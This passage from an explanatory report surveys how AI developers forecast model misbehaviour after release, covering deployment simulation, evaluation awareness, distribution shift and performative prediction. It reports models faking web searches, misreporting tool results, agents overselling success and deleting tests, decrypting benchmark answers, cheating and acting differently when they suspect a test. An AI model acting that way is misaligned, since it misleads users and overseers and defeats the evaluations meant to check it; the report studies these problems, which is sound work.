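A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a behavior will become more or less common. To test how well this can be predicted, the team compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a standard test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a category of harmful content changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), hardly better than chance. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

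So far, there has been only one real new kind of misbehavior for the audit in the third step to find. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. According to the team's later analysis, the audit would have caught this before release, but the behavior was fairly common. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. They calculate that this rules out any new kind with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit detects anything that appears ten times. About 20 cases would be expected at that rate, whereas the rule of three requires only 3 because it assumes that a tester will recognize a single failure.

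### Where the forecasts missed

The simplest rival forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, this means using each behavior's rate under the previous model, GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation gave no overall improvement on this. It was better for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. (The scoring rule was the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count.) A few categories show both how useful the method can be and how badly it can miss:

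| Behavior (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. Calculator hacking was forecast to fall sharply but rose sharply instead, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

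Deployment simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is useful when there is a change to predict. That interpretation is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

The advantage over Challenging Prompts is also less certain for exact rates than for directions. In the final results, deployment simulation gave the better estimate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The forecasts fixed in April had done so in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006), but the team then found errors in its inputs, and correcting them improved the Challenging Prompts estimates. Because Williams and colleagues made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmation.

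To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release. This is possible only afterwards, so it can explain a forecast but not improve it in time. Write r(A→B) for the rate when model A replies to conversations taken from model B's users, and r(A) for A's real rate after release. The error in the forecast is then a product of two errors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

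The first bracket compares the same model on the same kind of conversation inside and outside the simulation, so any difference comes from the simulation. The second bracket changes only the conversations, so it measures the error from using older conversations in place of newer ones. These errors can cancel. For example, if the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

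The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main problem was a difference between its software for generating replies and ChatGPT's, and it has since fixed this.

That is encouraging for models released a few months apart to similar users, but it does not show that old conversations are always a good guide to new ones. Even a perfect replay of the refund agent's first month would not have predicted the spread of the faulty wording. The theory of distribution shift addresses how far forecasts can remain accurate under such changes. Even in ChatGPT, behavior rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the models may explain some of this.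 The team had sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the new model uses tools. If a coding agent tries to read a file, the simulation has to supply one, and the original may have changed since the conversation took place. A single run can contain hundreds of such requests. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would make the test realistic but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

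Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to simulate the tools. It receives the agent's requests and generates the response that the real tool would probably have given. They give it the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a searchable collection of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. When a command needs only the code, the simulator can run it and return the actual result.

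They tested this on about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of each run and asked to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs this way, the rates of misbehavior were close to those in the original runs.

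These results are good evidence that the simulated responses look right, but weaker evidence about what would really have happened, since a made-up error message can be convincing even if the real command would have succeeded. The copied material is also less useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is most likely when its behavior has changed a lot. Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs avoids much of this difficulty. OpenAI has continued to use the method despite these limitations, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behavior from simulated Codex use.

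### What outsiders can estimate

Only OpenAI has access to its private conversations, but governments and independent researchers also need to know how models behave under realistic conditions, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The team had each of three models reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

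Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were still correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognize deception, but outsiders usually can't see it. Without it, the average error on the deception-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although a difference of this size could be chance. Since WildChat comes from ChatGPT, forecasts based on it may be more accurate for OpenAI's models than for those of other companies.

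Outsiders can also count what existing systems do in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to review 8,600 coding sessions. In a public collection called SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe "overselling", in which the agent overstates its success, and 1.9% contained severe cases of the agent weakening checks on its work without permission. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. In sessions from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

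These numbers all count real behavior, but the figures in the first set are more than ten times those in the second. The two collections have different users, tasks and mixes of models, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A company that used either set to forecast how often its own agents would oversell their work could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even the 0.0% is compatible with a small risk. If it means no cases in 3,671 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.08%.

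### The reply and what follows it

Deployment simulation forecasts the new model's next reply in a conversation that a user had with the old model. The simulation stops after that reply, so the new model's mistakes can't build up over several turns and the user can't react to them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But they were still trying to predict the rate of bad replies, which may depend little on how the user reacts.

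The reaction matters much more for predicting effects. One of the 20 categories covers replies that encourage users to depend on the chatbot emotionally. GPT-5.4 produced about 32 of these per 100,000 replies, three times the forecast. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown how many people became dependent as a result. Likewise, the rate at which a model helps with violent wrongdoing doesn't show how much violence will result. Some users will be writing fiction, some could have found the same help elsewhere, and a few may act on it.

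Single-reply forecasts are less useful for long tasks, even for predicting outputs. OpenAI reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and argues that tests should match real use in both length and mix of tasks. It now also builds tests from incidents in its own limited internal use.

### When a model recognizes a test

Sampling relies on a system behaving the same way in a test as it would in use on the same task. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might behave differently. This can distort a forecast even if the test's tasks are perfectly chosen, because the input can still contain signs of a test that real users' requests don't.

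Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell OpenAI's tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model complete trajectories from GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its work.

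| Share of cases | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the trajectory a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It mostly mistook real conversations for tests when people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations look almost exactly like real ones by these measures, which is a considerable advantage. However, the comparison did not include any traditional tests like Challenging Prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional tests also come from real use and aren't so easily recognized as tests.

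A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested during the test. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, the detector was right every time, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. However, its reasoning showed metagaming in 29% of cases.

Training can make a model reason more about being tested, even if no one intends it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines part of the training of o3, an earlier model, in which it learned to solve difficult problems through trial and reward. This part of the training included no alignment tasks, yet the share of alignment test cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about being tested also increased in tests where the overall length of the reasoning stayed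 about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

A model's reasoning may not reveal everything it has noticed about being tested. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model is under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of an earlier stage of training and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Later training might have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or only taught it not to mention the test. The researchers could not yet tell which, and the two explanations lead to very different forecasts of how the model will behave in situations that don't look like tests.

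A test can also mismeasure a model's ability if the model recognizes the test. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Answers obtained this way do not show how well the model would search for a user.

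### Which way the error goes

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use, some of them substantially. The tests were long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The result is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching, so that tests make them look too safe.

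They attribute this to the models often misunderstanding what the test was for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model could realize that it is in an alignment test, wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, and so carry out a dangerous instruction that it should have refused.

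The link between wrong guesses and large gaps is only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This is stronger evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behavior, but it does not show that they account for the whole gap.

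A small experiment with another company's model had a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting shortcut. When one line was added at the start, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These findings come from a single task, and peralice calls them tentative. They also may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line both announced a test and, by mentioning behavior, gave a good hint about what the test was for.

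Developers rarely publish the size of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the report gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, so readers can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

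Hsu and Arnesen found that the gap between tests and real use differed in size across their six models, and the line that hardly affected Fable 5.1 cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths. If a developer measures the gap for one model and uses it to correct forecasts for its successor, the correction may therefore be wrong. The direct way to measure the successor's gap is to compare its tests with its real use, which requires releasing it to at least some users first.

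## Predicting behaviour when conditions change

A forecast based on test results can be wrong even if the model never recognizes a test, because the cases it handles after release may differ from those in the test, a difference statisticians call distribution shift. A developer can correct the forecast for some shifts with simple arithmetic, but for others cannot detect the error from anything observable before release.

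### Three kinds of shift

As before, x stands for an input. Let t be the right answer to it, such as whether a customer is owed a refund. The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular right answer factors in two ways:

P(x, t) = P(x) × P(t | x) = P(t) × P(x | t)

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer to each input stays the same. This happens if the refund agent's shop opens in a new region and gets more requests in Spanish. In label shift, how often each right answer occurs, P(t), changes, but customers with the same kind of claim write as they did before. After Christmas, for example, a larger share of requests might come from people who are owed nothing. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and right answers, P(t | x), changes. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a request made on day 20 no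 longer deserves a refund.

The spread of the faulty wording was a covariate shift, since the customers who used it were owed nothing in either month. The agent's own approvals helped cause the shift. A developer who logs incoming requests could have seen the wording spread, but the new return period might not show up in those requests at all.

### Reweighting the test cases

Importance weighting corrects a forecast for covariate shift. It multiplies each test case by a weight, which is how much more common that kind of input is in use than in the test:

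w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x)

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 900 requests in English and 100 in Spanish. The agent gets 9 of the English requests and 10 of the Spanish ones wrong, so its error rate on the test is 1.9%. In the new region, 40% of requests are in Spanish. Each English request in the test therefore gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each Spanish request gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted number of errors is 9 × ⅔ + 10 × 4 = 46 per 1,000 requests, so the forecast error rate is 4.6%.

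To calculate the weights, the shop needs a sample of requests from the new region but not the right answers to them. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 500 here, so the estimate is about as precise as one from an unweighted test half the size.

If the test has no Spanish requests, there are no Spanish results to weight. The shop can only reuse the English error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%, depending on how the agent handles Spanish. Having very few cases is almost as bad, because the method is right on average but any single forecast could be badly wrong. The faulty wording went from 0.1% of requests to 5%, so each request with that wording gets a weight of 50. A test of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 37% chance of containing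 none, which makes the forecast of losses zero. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives the correct forecast of 5%, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives 10% or higher.

The shop also has to know which features of the input matter. No two long requests are identical, so in practice it would compare groups of requests, such as those in the same language. Weights based on language would not correct for a change in wording.

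### A bound with a term nobody can check

Learning theory can guarantee a limit on how much a model's accuracy changes, whereas weighting only gives an estimate. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest form, in which the change is at most the distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to any one event. For the faulty wording, this distance is 5% − 0.1% = 4.9 percentage points, and the agent's error rate rose by exactly that much.

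The bound is usually much looser. If each hospital's scanner leaves a recognizable mark on its images, the distance between two hospitals is 1, the maximum. The bound then allows accuracy to change by up to 100 points, even for a model that doesn't use the mark.

The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a more informative bound in 2010. It applies to a system h that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", and belongs to some family of possible classifiers:

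error in use of h ≤ test error of h + d + λ

The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on test inputs and how often they disagree on inputs in use. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of test error and error in use that any single classifier in the family can reach. A developer can estimate d from inputs alone, but λ depends on errors in use, so estimating it requires the right answers to inputs that arrive after release.

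In the return period example, suppose 30% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, and customers keep writing as they did before the change. The inputs have not changed, so d is zero. If the agent had a 1% test error under the old policy, its error in use is now about 30%. The bound still holds because any fixed rule for requests in that window is wrong under one policy or the other, which makes λ at least 30%.

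A developer who had not heard about the new policy would see the same requests and the same test score whether or not the policy had changed. λ is close to zero if it has not changed and 30% if it has, but the developer could not determine which is true from any number of unlabeled requests. With enough labels from use, the developer could measure the agent's error directly and would no longer need the bound.

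It is sometimes reasonable to assume that λ is small. A person who can recognize a dog in last year's photos can recognize one in this year's, so some rule must work for both. The assumption is much weaker for a shop's policies and other things that people can redefine.

### Accuracy on the line

Experiments around 2021 looked more encouraging than the theory. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models and tested each on images like its training data and on images from different conditions. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models that sort small photos into ten classes, the line explained 99.5% of the variation on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classify satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation on images from later years.

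The method plots models' accuracy under new conditions against their accuracy on the ordinary test. To get a straight line, it converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 97.7% becomes 2. If new conditions lower every position by 0.5 (an invented figure), a model with 90% on the ordinary test will get 78%, and one with 97.7% will get 93.3%. Once a new model has been tested under ordinary conditions, a forecaster can use the line to predict its accuracy under the new ones. But drawing the line requires labeled data from the new conditions and earlier models' results on that data, so the method only works for shifts that someone has already measured.

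The pattern had exceptions from the start. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumors in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on images from those hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate (no better than chance) to 95% accurate at a new hospital, which stained and photographed its tissue differently.

### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes training processes that are underspecified, meaning that they can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The developer can't use the test to choose between these models, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

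One example is a standard model of epidemics, in which each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from them. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, compared with 1.5% with the second.

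D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image models. They trained 50 copies of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test did not usefully predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

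The copies' average accuracy was still predictable on photos of familiar objects in unusual settings, because the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. But any two copies gave different answers for about 51% of these photos, compared with 25% of ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. A forecast of overall accuracy can therefore stay accurate when conditions change, even if a forecast of particular outputs would not.

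Underspecification gives different versions of a model different faults, whereas a shortcut that works on the training data tends to give them all the same one. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks did predict cancer in the training data, every accurate version would tend to use them, and testing one version without the marks would expose the fault in all of them. By contrast, 100 versions of an early language model were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat its stress tests even if its ordinary test score hasn't changed.

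### Where the line breaks

A strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data can hide a negative correlation on much of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,800 models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. Across these models, accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on images from a new hospital. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. Choosing a model for its higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals would have tended to select a worse model for that subset.

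The search was designed to find a bad subset, so such results could partly reflect the search itself. However, Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subset on models they had not used to find it, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. They found a negative correlation for about half of a set of online comments that language models had to label as toxic or not, but for only 6% of a set of drawings and photos.

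The choice of benchmarks also makes the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift look more reliable than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, find that most popular datasets for testing robustness lack the kind of shift that would make shortcuts harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can turn the correlation negative.

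Some methods try to forecast accuracy from unlabeled inputs, using signs such as the model's confidence or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail when the shift breaks a strong misleading association between a category and some other attribute. One would expect this from the Ben-David bound, because the methods lack information contained in the labels.

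### Language models and agents

For language models, even a change of wording is a shift in conditions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowers accuracy but leaves the ranking of models largely intact, as expected if accuracy after the shift rises linearly with accuracy before it. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that, across eight models and three benchmarks, the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording exceeded the share it solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 percentage points. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had a reported score of 93.4% on school mathematics problems but correctly answered every wording of fewer than 40% of the problems.

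That gap is a poor predictor of accuracy in use, because a user asks a question in only one wording. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 versions right for only 36% of problems. The result is more relevant to an agent that repeats a task daily with slightly different inputs and must never fail.

Much larger drops occur when developers train a model on a narrow task. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters solved every case of an artificial task when the cases were like those in their training. On new combinations of the same steps, their accuracy fell to 8.5% and 0.01%. A lack of variety in the training data may explain part of the drop. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small models on data in which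 certain words always played certain roles, then reversed the roles. Models trained with a small vocabulary failed, while those trained with a larger one still performed well. Today's leading models learn from far more varied data, so these experiments are better evidence about narrow training than about leading models.

An agent's tools and environment can change as well as the requests it receives. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the requests, available actions, observations and subject area in a controlled sandbox. Agents did worse under these shifts whether they had learned by copying examples or through trial and reward. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. In the new environments, most agents did better than before training but considerably worse than agents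 trained for those environments, and a few did worse than before training. The results depended heavily on the new environment.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) shows that agents' skills can carry over to unfamiliar work. An agent trained on customer support in one simulated company improved by 7.4% on a different retailer's customer service, and it also improved on a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, including grading coursework and managing servers. For a forecast, though, the average gain matters less than how much gains vary between environments, because a customer will use the agent in a particular one.

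Benchmark scores leave a similar uncertainty for the strongest current models. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard expected of employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) attribute the gap between benchmark scores and real work partly to benchmarks being weighted towards tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers training models for the benchmarks. The tests cover only one organization's work.

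### Predicting an agent from its past choices

All of these methods forecast scores. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, instead ask which decisions an agent might make in new conditions, given a complete record of its decisions and their results in old ones. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model of the world, which an observer can't see, and chose the decision with the best expected result under that model.

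Three definitions set up the problem:

- An agent is **grounded** in an environment if its internal model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there.
- It is **weakly predictable** under a given shift if at least one decision would be worse than some alternative according to every internal model that fits the record. An observer then knows that the agent will not make that decision.
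- It is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

For safety, weak predictability can be enough, provided that the decision it rules out is the dangerous one.

In the medical example, a grounded AI chooses between treatments A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. The developer wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which the records don't distinguish. The table shows which treatments work for each kind without the second drug, and which work with it according to each of two possible internal models.

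| Kind of patient | Usual level | Without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit every observation made without the drug. They make the same predictions for patients of kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is at level 1 even without the drug. They differ only about the other 60%, whom nobody has observed at level 1. An AI with model 1 would choose B for patients on the drug, and an AI with model 2 would choose A.

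Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when a shift fixes some variable at a known value. The observer compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. The observer uses the recorded results for patients who already have that value, and assumes that for everyone else the first decision always fails and the second always succeeds. If the first still does better, the agent will not choose the second. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the observer can't rule out any decision, because each decision in every pair does better than the other under some internal model that fits the record.

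In the example, B cures all the patients who are naturally at level 1, who make up 40% of the total, so its worst-case cure rate is 0.4. A cures half of them, and in its best case it also cures the 60% who are usually at level 0, for a rate of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B's worst case minus A's best case is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the reverse comparison, A's worst case is 0.2 and B's best case is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, a difference of −0.8. Because neither difference is positive, neither treatment can be ruled out.

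The record still narrows the possible range of the AI's expected advantage for B over A, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range would have been narrower if level 1 had been more common. With the same cure rates at level 1, an observer could rule out A once more than two thirds of patients were naturally at that level. Like importance weighting, the theorem relies on the old conditions containing enough cases that resemble the new ones.

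### Competence, optimality and the range

Grounding is an assumption of competence, most plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and reward in the environment in question. The record must also include every available decision, so the record of an agent that always prescribed B would contain too little information. The range widens if the agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong. Allowing a total variation distance of 0.1 between its model and the real environment moves the two bounds in the medical example from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

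Optimality is the assumption that the agent always makes the best decision according to its model. Bellot and colleagues relax this by ruling out a decision only if another beats it by some minimum margin. They also consider an agent that has learned to pursue something slightly different from what its developers measured. If recovery by the developers' measure also counts as recovery by the agent's measure at least 90% of the time, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the record is useless and both bounds return to −1.

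The agent must also take the change into account. An agent that did not know about the second drug would presumably keep prescribing B, which worked for more patients in the record. A further theorem shows that if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, no record of past behavior can rule out any decision. Shifts of this kind often occur in open environments.

More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, since the calculation already uses exact probabilities. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that when two explanations imply the same observations, more observations of that kind cannot decide between them. Records from other environments can help, such as a trial in which some patients take the second drug, and so can knowledge of causes. If no other factor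 affected both recovery and blood pressure, the cure rates seen at level 1 would apply to everyone, and a grounded AI that knew this would choose B.

A system's internals may also provide evidence, although current methods mostly predict whether an answer will be correct rather than which decision an agent will make. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses internal features that help cause a model's answers. One such method predicted correctness best in eight of ten tests with changes such as added typos or a different language. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) had less success predicting whether a model's program would work. When the programming language changed, trained predictors lost most of their advantage over the model's own confidence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,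 the remaining lead was about 0.05 for one model and zero for the other.

A range can still be enough to make a decision. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. If either treatment would be acceptable for patients on the second drug, the hospital can use the AI for them without knowing which one it will choose. If treatment A would be dangerous for them, the hospital should leave those patients to a doctor until it has evidence from patients who take both drugs.

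## Modelling how the environment responds

Even if the hospital could predict every treatment the AI will choose, it would not know how many patients will recover, because that also depends on how well the treatments work and what doctors and patients do with the advice. The factor P(e | x, y, w) in the formula for effects represents this dependence. It is especially hard to estimate when the environment adapts to the system, because conditions then change in response to the system's outputs as well as outside causes.

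### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to that road and fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

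A correct forecast can still be a bad one. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher default rate, and the higher payments cause more defaults. Say the actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. Before the bank used predictions, 10% of borrowers defaulted, so its first model predicts 10%. The bank then retrains the model on each year's results.

| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
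|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The process settles at 20%, where the prediction is exactly right and retraining changes nothing. Defaults are now twice as common as they were before the bank began predicting them. This model would score higher than the first one on a test of accuracy, although fewer borrowers defaulted under the first.

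Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the standard definitions. Let θ stand for a model's settings, which in this example are just the predicted rate. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of cases that will result from deploying the model θ. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, or error score, on cases from a distribution D. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that result from its own deployment:

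PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. With the Brier score as the loss, the stable prediction of 20% has a performative risk of 0.16, and the optimal prediction of 0% has a risk of 0.10. The optimal prediction is ten percentage points too low, but its risk is lower because it leads to cheap loans and therefore few defaults, and it is easier to get a good Brier score on rare events.

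Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which fits the model to current conditions, and steering, which changes the conditions. Predicting 0% works by steering. The bank would have little reason to try it, because on data collected at the stable point it would score 0.20, worse than the current model's 0.16. The bank can check that its model is stable using only its current data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that to check that the model is optimal, the bank would have to know what would happen under every other model. The optimum also depends on the loss, so the best prediction could change if the loss counted the bank's profits.

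### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the environment, the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one into the other, using the cheapest plan.
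- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the model's settings change. It has to curve at least this much everywhere.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a case changes by one unit.

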